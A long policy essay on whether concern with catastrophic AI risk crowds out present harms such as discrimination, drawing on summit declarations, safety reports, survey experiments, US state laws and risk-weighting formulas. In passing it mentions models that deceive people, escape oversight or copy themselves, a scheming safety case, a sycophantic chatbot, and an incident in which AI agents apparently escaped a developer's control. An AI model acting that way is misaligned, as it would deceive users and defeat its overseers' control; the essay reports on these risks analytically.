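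| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Public interest, access and sustainability | Concentrated markets, unequal access, environmental costs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Access, growth, skills and energy efficiency | None beyond general concerns about security and energy |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, notes that AI was already in use in housing, employment and justice, and calls fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". But the countries mostly welcomed the work of "existing fora" on these problems. Their own agenda was to identify the dangers of the most capable models, build shared evidence about them, and develop policies and safety tests. They justified this agenda by the potential for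 "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and the speed of AI progress.

Days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations and individuals objected to this emphasis in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and called the summit a "missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions. They complained that the summit focused on speculative dangers from the biggest companies' models and gave those companies too much influence, while excluding the workers and communities AI affected most. Their examples of present harm included algorithms firing workers and unfairly profiling loan applicants. Harris made a similar point in London on the summit's first day.

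The declaration partly answered the letter by naming bias and privacy, but it set out no programme of work on them. The letter also raised the question of who takes part in choosing the harms, which a longer list would not settle. Someone who has lost a job because of faulty software is likely to rank AI's dangers differently from an executive at a company that builds large models.

In Seoul, the ministers promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", but their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is specific only about severe risks. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Their examples were models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, escape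 oversight or copy themselves without permission. The sections on innovation and inclusivity deal mainly with sharing AI's benefits, training workers and limiting energy use. The statement gave ministries a starting point for testing weapons risks, but nothing comparable for discrimination.

France changed the subject with the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), in which participants aimed to advance the public interest, narrow digital divides, avoid concentrated markets, improve the future of work and make AI environmentally sustainable. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives the number of signatories. Britain and the United States did not sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.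 That same week, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "bias". Its seven themes include affordable access to AI, training, science and energy efficiency. The participants noted the importance of understanding "potential security aspects" and supported voluntary measures led by industry. Britain, the United States and China all endorsed the text, which was easy to do because it commits nobody to anything.

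Between 2023 and 2026, as models became much more capable, concern about severe harm almost disappeared from the summit texts but became more dominant in the British and American institutes. Both were responding to the same models, so the host governments' interests explain the summits' priorities better than the danger of the technology does. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France had its own AI industry to promote, and India wanted wider access. A series of summits also has some reason to vary its topics, and officials could continue technical work on safety elsewhere.

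### Access as a priority of lower-income countries

Critics in lower-income countries have often said that the focus on frontier risk reflects the priorities of rich countries. A government whose hospitals lack reliable electricity may worry more about paying for computing power, or about chatbots that work poorly in local languages, than about a model escaping human control. If a few countries own the models, they also have more influence over which dangers get attention.

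The lists of signatories partly support this complaint. The countries whose leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration were all wealthy, and India, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Rwanda are listed only in the ministers' statement. As more countries joined, the texts gave more space to access and development. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants hoped to find a way to keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies, and that some left with mixed feelings because the summit produced few binding commitments.

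Catastrophe concerns poorer countries too. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all joined the Bletchley Declaration, and a pandemic would probably hurt countries with weak health systems most. The New Delhi summit's declaration gave priority to the problem that many people may not get useful AI at all, which no threshold based on a model's size or the deaths it causes can measure. It did not adopt the critics' list of present harms, and it would help a wrongly rejected benefits claimant no more than the Bletchley Declaration would.

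### The two International AI Safety Reports

The Bletchley countries also commissioned a shared review of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel, but the experts writing the review have "full discretion" over its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The British institute hosts the review's secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. This puts the staff close to a body with a security remit, but it doesn't show that the institute influenced the findings.

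The first full report, published in January 2025, dealt only with general-purpose AI, so it left out single-purpose systems such as welfare-scoring models. It still covered a wide range of harms, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as fake sexual images, bias, privacy, copyright, job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of the market in a few companies.

The second report, from February 2026, covers less. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins both describe its focus as "emerging risks", those that arise from the most advanced abilities. It still deals with fraud, fake images, manipulation, unreliable systems and jobs, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have their own sections. The experts narrowed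 the report because, they said, careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report would complement broader work such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which was created only in August 2025.

Dividing scientific work this way is sensible, because experts add more by reviewing an unsettled question than by confirming again that models can discriminate. But a harm can then drop out of the report because the evidence for it is already good. A legislator who used the second report as a guide to AI's most important harms would misunderstand its purpose.

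Politicians can also choose which of a broad report's findings to cite. In his letter about the renamed institute, Kyle cited the first report's warning that dangers may come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The report, then less than a month old, also had a section on bias, which he did not mention.

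## Does concern with catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that catastrophe laws leave out present harms, and that talk of catastrophe also draws attention away from people harmed by AI today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the editorial was right, even a well-drafted law on biological weapons might leave benefits claimants worse off by taking up time that legislators could have spent on them.

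Catastrophic risks and present harms could compete for public concern, legislators' time, or money and expert labour. Researchers have tested only the first with experiments.

### What alarming headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

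Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

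The table shows how the existential headlines affected these ratings. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
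| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in February they also made people more worried about immediate harm. Alarming news about AI may make readers warier of AI in general.

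Only the drop of 0.42 in May looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, about three would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After correction for multiple tests, the drop narrowly missed that level. The June experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every harm instead of one chosen at random, showed a slight rise. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely, but a much smaller one is possible.

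This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about politics. Participants answered in the same session, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage, which the control group had also lived through. The ratings also did not require participants to choose between harms. Someone can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one bill cannot spend it on another. The first two experiments also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but the article's test of the distraction claim uses the ratings.

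Hoes told the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers does "not automatically" make people less alert to current ones. A blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further and cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, is more careful. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open who sets the agenda, who gets funding and what regulators attend to. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

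The critics' complaint was mostly about institutions from the start. The groups that protested before the Bletchley summit objected to who was included, and a survey of newspaper readers cannot show whether ministers who have just met the heads of AI companies will still make time to meet trade unions.

### How the question changes the ranking

In the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant each kind of harm would be if it happened, people rated them about equally. Pollsters will therefore find more concern about immediate harms such as bias and job loss if they ask which danger is more likely, but may find no difference if they ask which would be worse.

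In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI's dangers on 1,063 people. They report that concern rises when a message is about lost jobs, strained relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. Their explanations include that people avoid thinking about death and don't see how extinction relates to their own lives. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms as well.

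Experts' rankings depend on definitions too. In late 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogues AI's dangers, put 24 types of risk to 272 experts in three rounds, and published the results as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses, or comparable harm to society. Even assuming better precautions, the experts put five risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe:

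- AI with dangerous capabilities;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
- environmental harm;
- inequality and unemployment;
- the concentration of power.

They gave all 24 risks, which include unfair discrimination, at least a 5% chance.

Two of the five risks would fit under a Californian catastrophe law, but inequality and environmental damage clearly would not. The survey's threshold was 20,000 times California's for deaths and 100 times for financial loss, but it also counted "comparable" harm to society and did not require a single incident. Many experts evidently think that slow, diffuse harm can be catastrophic, so it is misleading to treat every concern with catastrophe as competing with concern about jobs or discrimination.

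### What federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of American federal texts. It uses 684 federal documents from AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, covering January 2020 to January 2026. Each document was scored on each of the 24 risks as having no coverage, a brief mention or "good coverage", which usually meant at least a paragraph setting out specific measures. One document could cover several risks.

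| Risk | Documents that cover it at all | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 84 (12%) | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |

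The number of documents on fraud is uncertain. One of the remaining categories covers fraud and sexual images, and another covers weapons and cyberattacks. One has 160 documents and the other 112, but the paper's table swaps their definitions, so either count could belong to fraud. The numbering in the expert survey suggests, but does not confirm, that the 160 documents belong to weapons. Either way, both categories appear more often than discrimination.

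More documents mention dangerous capabilities than mention discrimination, which fits the critics' suspicion. But documents that mention discrimination are more likely to do something specific about it, so almost the same number cover each risk well. Loss of control, the most speculative of the catastrophic risks, hardly appears. Most federal attention goes to ordinary questions of whether AI systems are secure and work properly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found much the same in AGORA's full set of about 1,000 documents, where power centralisation and environmental harm were among the least covered risks.

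These numbers are rough. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. The team chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes, but the comparison used only six documents. The MIT project also found that its models tended to overstate the coverage of documents that contained general language about governance. A proposal that never became law also counts as much as a major executive order.

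AGORA also leaves out most laws that do not mention AI. This matters a lot for discrimination, because an employer's main legal duty not to discriminate comes from civil rights laws much older than hiring software. No equally old body of law covers AI models that evade their developers' control. A legislature might therefore write more new text about catastrophe even if it cared more about discrimination.

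### What the states passed

State trackers are better at showing change from year to year, although they define AI laws differently. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counts 144 new state laws in 2025. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) count 159 in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*. MultiState's definition is broad enough to include laws on driverless cars and budget items, according to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

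Laws about catastrophe are a tiny share of either count. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 restrict deepfakes and two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concern frontier safety. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), an Institute for Family Studies memo that argues against sweeping preemption, sorts 276 laws from 2023 to 2025. It lists 82 on deepfakes and 24 on discrimination and other high-risk decisions, a group that also includes limits on facial recognition and on automated refusals of health care.

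Only two of the laws in Hayden's memo deal directly with deepfakes in telemarketing and telephone scams. California requires automated calls to disclose an AI-generated voice, and Texas lets victims sue people who use AI-generated media to exploit them financially. By comparison, 29 laws address sexual deepfakes of adults. Both are present harms, so concern with catastrophe cannot explain the difference. A large part of the reason is probably that ordinary fraud law already covers a swindler who uses a cloned voice, whereas many states had no crime that clearly fitted a fake sexual image.

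State legislators often proposed bills to address AI discrimination in 2025, but those bills did badly in the last stage of lawmaking. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills introduced that year that could affect companies. About 12% concerned high-risk or automated decisions and another 10% employment, while 5% concerned AI safety and 3% frontier models. By this measure, legislators proposed more than twice as many bills on decisions about people as on the safety of large models. Yet no state enacted a new general law on high-risk decisions that year. Virginia came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill its legislature had passed.

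The retreat continued in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July and describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in its *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up*, says instead that broad AI statutes "continued to expand" and lists Colorado among the most active states. Both descriptions can hold because states can pass more AI statutes while weakening the duties in them. Colorado, for example, dropped its duty to prevent discrimination but kept rules on notice and explanation.

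### Did frontier laws take the place of discrimination laws?

Broad discrimination bills failed in 2025 and 2026, while California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophe. This timing fits the critics' view that concern with catastrophe crowds out present harms, but federal politics could have produced both results even if no legislator gave up one kind of law to get the other. Brennen and colleagues attribute the retreat from discrimination bills partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which made discrimination a riskier subject. They also think the administration's attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws prompted some Democratic states to pass strong ones, including the RAISE Act.

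Business pressure is another explanation. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups fought laws like Colorado's, arguing that they would slow innovation. Opposition from companies and, in Europe, late technical standards explain Colorado's repeal and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules better than concern with catastrophe does.

The states that passed frontier laws seem to have done more about present harms than most other states, which is the opposite of what we would expect if frontier laws crowded out others. MultiState counts 38 major actions on AI by California in recent years, 16 by Texas, 15 each by Illinois and New York, and 14 by Utah, so all three states with frontier laws are among the four most active. In the same year as SB 53, California also passed laws on companion chatbots, on services that keep deepfake pornography sites running, and on pricing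 software that uses competitors' private data. Illinois already prohibited employers from using predictive software to discriminate by race, including indirectly through postcodes.

This comparison is weak evidence at best. California is a big state that legislates on nearly everything, and nobody can observe what it would have passed in 2025 without SB 53. Still, a strong crowding-out effect should produce some visible sign, and there is none in the three states.

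The laws that took the place of broad discrimination bills mostly addressed other present harms. By July 2026 states had passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, which mainly require warnings that the chatbot is not human and precautions against self-harm and sexual content involving children. At least six more restricted health insurers' use of AI. Illinois passed the only new frontier safety law, although Connecticut gave whistleblower protection to employees of frontier developers. Brennen thinks federal policy also influenced this choice, because Trump's executive order had marked child safety as a subject that states could safely regulate. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise describes bills on chatbots, health and pricing spreading alongside closer scrutiny of frontier models.

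### Laws on paper

Even a perfect count of laws would be a poor measure of protection, because it leaves out the limits on what courts can do. Algorithmic discrimination is hard to take to court, according to *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of American federal court opinions on AI. The harm is often spread over many people whose circumstances differ, so their claims are difficult to combine into a class action, and each claim alone may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. Courts also usually require actual harm, so they can do little about a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone.

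Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to account for enforcement when scoring 21 laws and policies on 29 risks. A risk scored 0 if the document ignored it and 3 if the document included both safeguards and a means of enforcing them. The average score was 0.64. Franklin found almost no enforcement mechanisms and almost no coverage of economic and social risks. The scores are one person's judgment, but they suggest that a harm can be left out of enforcement even when no other harm has crowded it out, which people arguing over distraction tend to overlook.

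### Money and expert time

Concern with catastrophe most plausibly crowds out present harms where resources are fixed, but there are few useful figures on how those resources are divided. None of these trackers totals research grants or regulators' staff by the harm they address, so there are no totals for comparing work on discrimination with work on biological weapons. A budget line for "AI research" could fund either or neither.

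Most state spending on AI seems to address neither catastrophe nor present harms. Hayden counts 43 AI-related budget laws in 28 states between 2023 and 2025, and some of the largest sums were for education. Wyoming, Iowa and Florida each approved $2.5 million or more for AI-related courses, and North Carolina gave its state university $3.5 million for AI research. Other money went to retraining workers, supporting start-ups and forecasting wildfires. A state official who wants to hire someone to inspect welfare software competes for funds more with the promotion of AI than with efforts to prevent catastrophe.

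Colorado's legislature allowed two days a week of staff time for overseeing the state's new law on automated decisions. That is very little, but concern with catastrophe cannot be the cause, because Colorado has no frontier safety law to which the staff time could have gone instead.

Expert labour is also less interchangeable than money. A chemist who checks a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would probably not otherwise be investigating a city's benefits office. A statistician or an engineer who knows how to test large models could do either job, and a philanthropist's next grant could fund either. To test properly for crowding out, researchers would follow the same funders and institutions from before 2023 and see whether their spending on work against discrimination fell as their spending on catastrophic risk rose.

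The British AI Security Institute, which dropped bias from its focus when it turned to security, is the closest to a documented case of crowding out. But the change also favoured work on present harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse, along with work on weapons. Judging how much research on discrimination was lost would require knowing how many of the institute's staff worked on bias before February 2025 and what they did afterwards.

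## Is the choice of target harm a value judgment?

Even if concern with catastrophe does not reduce work on present harms, legislators have to choose which harm a law should prevent. Many critics think this choice depends on values, and that talk of thresholds and measurement makes it look technical. Defenders can agree that values play a part and still consider a law aimed at preventing catastrophes reasonable.

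### What to count, and in what units

The idea that nobody can measure risk without judging what matters is much older than AI policy. In *Risk*, a 1989 guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff explains that before calculating anything, an analyst has to decide which consequences to include, what units to count them in and how far into the future to follow them. Research can show how many people a technology kills and how many lose their homes because of it, but not how many lost homes are as bad as one death.

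Whether a technology looks safe can depend on the unit used to measure its harm. Coal mines in the 1980s had far fewer accidental deaths per ton of coal than 30 years earlier, but slightly more per employee, because each miner produced more. Both figures are correct, but a government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to count deaths per ton, while a union leader has reason to count deaths per worker.

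Fischhoff adds that measuring only one kind of harm favours technologies that do harm in many ways. AI is such a technology, and the US state laws count only casualties and property damage. The table shows how these laws treat four kinds of harm and, for each, another measure that a reasonable legislator might have chosen.

| Harm | How the US state laws count it | Another possible measure |
|---|---|---|
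| Death | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Years of life lost |
| Loss of property | More than $1 billion in one incident | Share of each victim's savings |
| Loss of dignity, as from a fake sexual image | Not counted | Number of people depicted |
| Unequal treatment | Not counted | Difference between groups in wrong decisions |

The states' limits also imply a rate of exchange between lives and money. If 50 casualties are as serious as $1 billion in damage, each casualty is worth $20 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per life at the time of Rheinberger and Treich's (2016) review of how regulators treat disasters, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. At that rate, 50 deaths would equal $400 million in damage. The state laws also count a serious injury the same as a death. Facts about AI don't determine these numbers, though legislators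 may have had good reasons for choosing them.

The choice of target harm is often accidental. Fischhoff writes that a definition of risk typically follows the custom of whichever scientific discipline studied the problem first, or the limits of an agency's jurisdiction. The EU's drafters similarly favoured risks that companies already listed in their own safety policies.

In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic calls defining risk "an exercise in power" because the definition determines which policy looks best. The definition does have that effect, but this does not make every definition equally good, and Slovic also insists that danger is real.

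### How large is a catastrophe?

Definitions of an AI catastrophe differ widely in how much harm they require. The state laws set the threshold at 50 casualties. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population. This is roughly 800 million people, or 16 million times the states' figure, though it includes everyone affected, not only the dead and injured.

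Google DeepMind has acknowledged that developers cannot settle this question. In a passage quoted in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company leaves the exact limit for severe harm to society's "collective risk tolerance and conceptualisation of harm". But the same passage says that a harm which happens regularly is not severe. The company has therefore already excluded everyday discrimination, however widespread, and left only the borderline cases for society to decide.

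A high damage threshold can also cause early warnings to be missed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety work with older branches of safety engineering, asks whether a fault in a model's goals becomes a hazard only once it causes billions of dollars in damage. For example, a chatbot that has learned to please its users may reinforce their prejudices. If the same fault could make a more capable model dangerous, engineers have a reason to record it while the harm is still small.

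### A score for disasters and separate deaths

Suppose one kind of AI accident has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once, while another kind kills 20 people a year in separate events. A simple formula for comparing them is:

score = p × n^a

Here p is the yearly probability of an event, or the yearly number of events if they are frequent. The number of deaths in each event is n, and a sets the extra weight for large disasters. If a is 1, the score is the expected number of deaths a year. If a is greater than 1, each death counts for more when many people die together.

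| Rule | The possible disaster | The 20 separate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.84 | 3.3 | 20 |
| a = 1 | 10 | 20 |
| a = 1.1 | 20 | 20 |
| a = 1.2 | 40 | 20 |
| a = 1, but only events with more than 50 deaths count | 10 | 0 |

The separate deaths score 20 for any value of a, because 1 to any power is 1. At a = 1, which gives disasters no extra weight, they deserve twice as much attention as the possible accident. At a = 1.2, they deserve half as much. The priorities reverse at about a = 1.1, and testing an AI model cannot show whether the right value is above or below that.

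A rule that counts only events with more than 50 deaths gives the separate deaths a score of zero, even if there were 20,000 of them a year. No value of a produces this result, so even someone who wants to give disasters much more weight needs another reason for the cut-off. One possible practical reason is that a duty to investigate every small event would be expensive.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm, which is equivalent to a = 1, so many small attacks matter as much as one large attack with the same total harm. Its method estimates how much harm would happen without AI and how much AI adds. But this still requires first choosing which harms to estimate, and a model of cyberattacks and biological weapons leaves out biased hiring.

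### Do people want disasters to count for more?

Regulators have often assumed that deaths in a disaster should count for more than the same number of deaths spread across smaller accidents. Several European countries limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. Such a rule gives disasters extra weight if it requires accidents that are ten times as deadly to be more than ten times as rare.

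Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject all formulas based only on the number of deaths, whether or not they give extra weight to disasters. They do so partly because an accident can signal future trouble. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so these formulas would score it zero, but it showed that hundreds of AI agents could escape their developer's control. A regulator might learn more from that than from a much deadlier accident with a familiar cause.

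Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved mathematically that giving extra weight to disasters can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a danger kills one person in a group of 100 on average. If one person bears the whole risk, exactly one person dies. If everyone has an independent 1% chance of dying, there is a 26% chance that two or more die. Sharing the risk equally therefore makes a larger disaster possible. Someone who judges only by the number of deaths cannot consistently favour both equal risks and the avoidance of disasters.

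Experiments on this dilemma have produced conflicting results. In Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), 100 of 118 people preferred losing one unidentified person for certain to exposing everyone to an independent risk, according to Rheinberger and Treich. But when two other researchers later repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

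Most of the evidence is against giving disasters extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on life-and-death choices. In 13 of them, people preferred to risk a large disaster rather than accept more frequent small accidents. Three showed the opposite preference and three were mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 67% of participants thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. The value of 0.84 in the table comes from a study of road accidents in which people gave more weight to how often accidents happened than to how many people died in each.

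These results do not show that the public would reject laws against AI catastrophes. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. The type of danger also matters, since a study of nuclear accidents was among the three that found people wanted to avoid disasters. An AI system that escapes control probably seems more like a nuclear accident than a car crash.

Even a consistent preference might not be a good guide. The US president and vice-president travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together. If one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, each person's risk is the same however they split up, but sharing a plane almost eliminates the chance that some will mourn the others. Whether deaths are worse when they happen together depends on what the survivors lose.

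The case for giving larger losses extra weight is easier to accept at the largest scale. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain death of 200 people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he thought the larger loss should have priority because losing most of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. It would also destroy hospitals, courts and much else that the survivors need. Fifty deaths would not have these effects, so Sunstein's argument supports a law about catastrophes but not the states' limit.

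### Can many small harms outweigh a large one?

The formula compares only numbers of deaths, but a legislator also has to compare a few deaths with many lesser harms, such as lost savings or wrongly refused benefits. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to add these harms up.

T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, gives the example of a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks at a television station. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. Alastair Norcross replies that enough small harms can outweigh even a death. He points out that most people accept speed limits that let everyone travel faster, even though lower limits would save some lives.

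Alex Voorhoeve proposes a middle way, which is to add up lesser harms only if each is serious enough relative to the greatest harm at stake. Any number of brief headaches would then count for nothing against a life, but preventing many people from becoming permanently bedridden could matter more than saving one life.

The harms that critics care about are seldom as small as a missed football match, although Scanlon's position may seem to favour laws that ignore small harms. A family that loses its home after a false accusation of fraud has a serious complaint, and so does a woman whose classmates share a fake sexual image of her. On Voorhoeve's view, many such harms could well outweigh a death, but brief delays in an automated service would not.

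None of the three positions justifies counting harm by incident. For Norcross, the total harm matters, whether it happens in one event or thousands. Scanlon and Voorhoeve focus on how badly each person suffers, and someone who dies alone loses as much as someone who dies with 50 others. Any justification for the single-incident condition must therefore come from effects on society as a whole, such as overwhelmed hospitals, or from what a regulator can investigate.

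### Unknown probabilities and future people

The formula also requires a known probability, but estimates for AI disasters vary widely. Suppose half the experts put the yearly chance of the 1,000-death accident at 10% and the other half at 0.01%. Averaging their estimates gives about 5%, or 50 expected deaths a year, which is more than the 20 separate deaths. A regulator who trusts only the lower estimate expects 0.1 deaths a year. The experts' evidence may justify trusting one group more, but if it doesn't, the regulator has to decide how cautious to be.

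Counting future people can make the differences much larger. The American judge Richard Posner valued the prevention of human extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion, according to Rheinberger and Treich. He assumed a population of 12 billion and valued each life at $28 million. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $336 billion. Some philosophers think Posner's figure is far too small because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. If those people count fully, almost any chance of extinction outweighs every present harm.

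Critics such as van der Geest associate compute thresholds with longtermism. Some supporters of thresholds are longtermists, but the state laws do not depend on that view. Someone who cares only about people alive today can want to prevent an accident that kills 51 people, even though it would not threaten humanity's future. A longtermist might object that the laws set the number of deaths far too low.

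### Rights and lives

All these calculations assume that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. Many people think this is not true of rights. If equal treatment is a right, a government may not let a welfare office discriminate just because the money saved by skipping bias checks would prevent a few deaths elsewhere.

Discrimination is awkward to fit into a system of thresholds because a threshold implies that some amount of harm below it is acceptable. Safety engineers routinely accept a very small chance of death, but a government cannot easily call any amount of racial discrimination acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and for social and economic harm, while others see serious difficulties in treating such harms in risk management terms.

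However, treating discrimination as a violation of rights doesn't settle how much a government should spend on preventing it. A ban costs little to write, but enforcing it takes inspectors, and the money for them could instead go to hospitals or tests of dangerous models. Even someone who would never discriminate to save a life has to decide how many inspectors to fund.

People worried about catastrophe also appeal to absolute limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces proposals for "red lines" in AI partly to arms control and "the ethics of absolute constraints". The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign seeks clear, verifiable limits on risks that everyone would find unacceptable. Lawmakers can also set absolute limits on harms short of catastrophe, as the EU's AI Act does with its outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition at work.

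### One law among many

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and reply that a threshold sets the scope of only one law. A fire code does not cover food poisoning, but nobody concludes that the legislators who passed it were indifferent to food poisoning. One has to examine all of a government's laws together to find out what it values.

This reply is correct about individual laws, but the differences between laws may still reflect a value judgment. If a state requires developers to look for catastrophic risks in advance but lets victims of discrimination sue only afterwards, there may be a practical reason, such as the missing technical standards that delayed the EU's rules on hiring. Without such a reason, the difference suggests that lawmakers consider one harm more important.

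Inferring values from a set of laws that nobody designed as a whole can also be misleading. Different legislatures wrote American discrimination law, fraud law and the new AI laws over many decades, and a gap between them may exist only because no committee was responsible for the subject. An accidental gap leaves people as unprotected as a deliberate one, but it gives them more reason to ask for a new law than to accuse anyone of contempt.

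### Why catastrophes may need a separate rule

After a small accident, victims can sue and regulators can correct the rule that failed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that this is impossible after an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent collapse, because nobody would be able to learn from the failure.

Lack of money becomes a problem at a much smaller scale. Rheinberger and Treich note that a company may not have enough to compensate the victims of a large accident, which reduces its incentive to prevent one. If a company worth $50 million causes $1 billion in damage, it can pay for at most 5% of it, and its owners bear none of the rest. Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive, but a large enough disaster might bankrupt the insurers or stop the courts from working.

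This is a good argument for acting before a catastrophe happens, but it fits the state laws poorly. The companies least able to pay $1 billion are small ones, which the laws exempt from their main duties. A large developer might well be able to pay. A law based on this argument would have to set its threshold by comparing the possible damage with the developer's resources.

Many smaller harms are irreversible too. No court can restore the years that Dutch children spent in care after the benefits scandal. If the irreversibility of some harms is a reason to act in advance, it is also a reason for a welfare office to test its model before using it.

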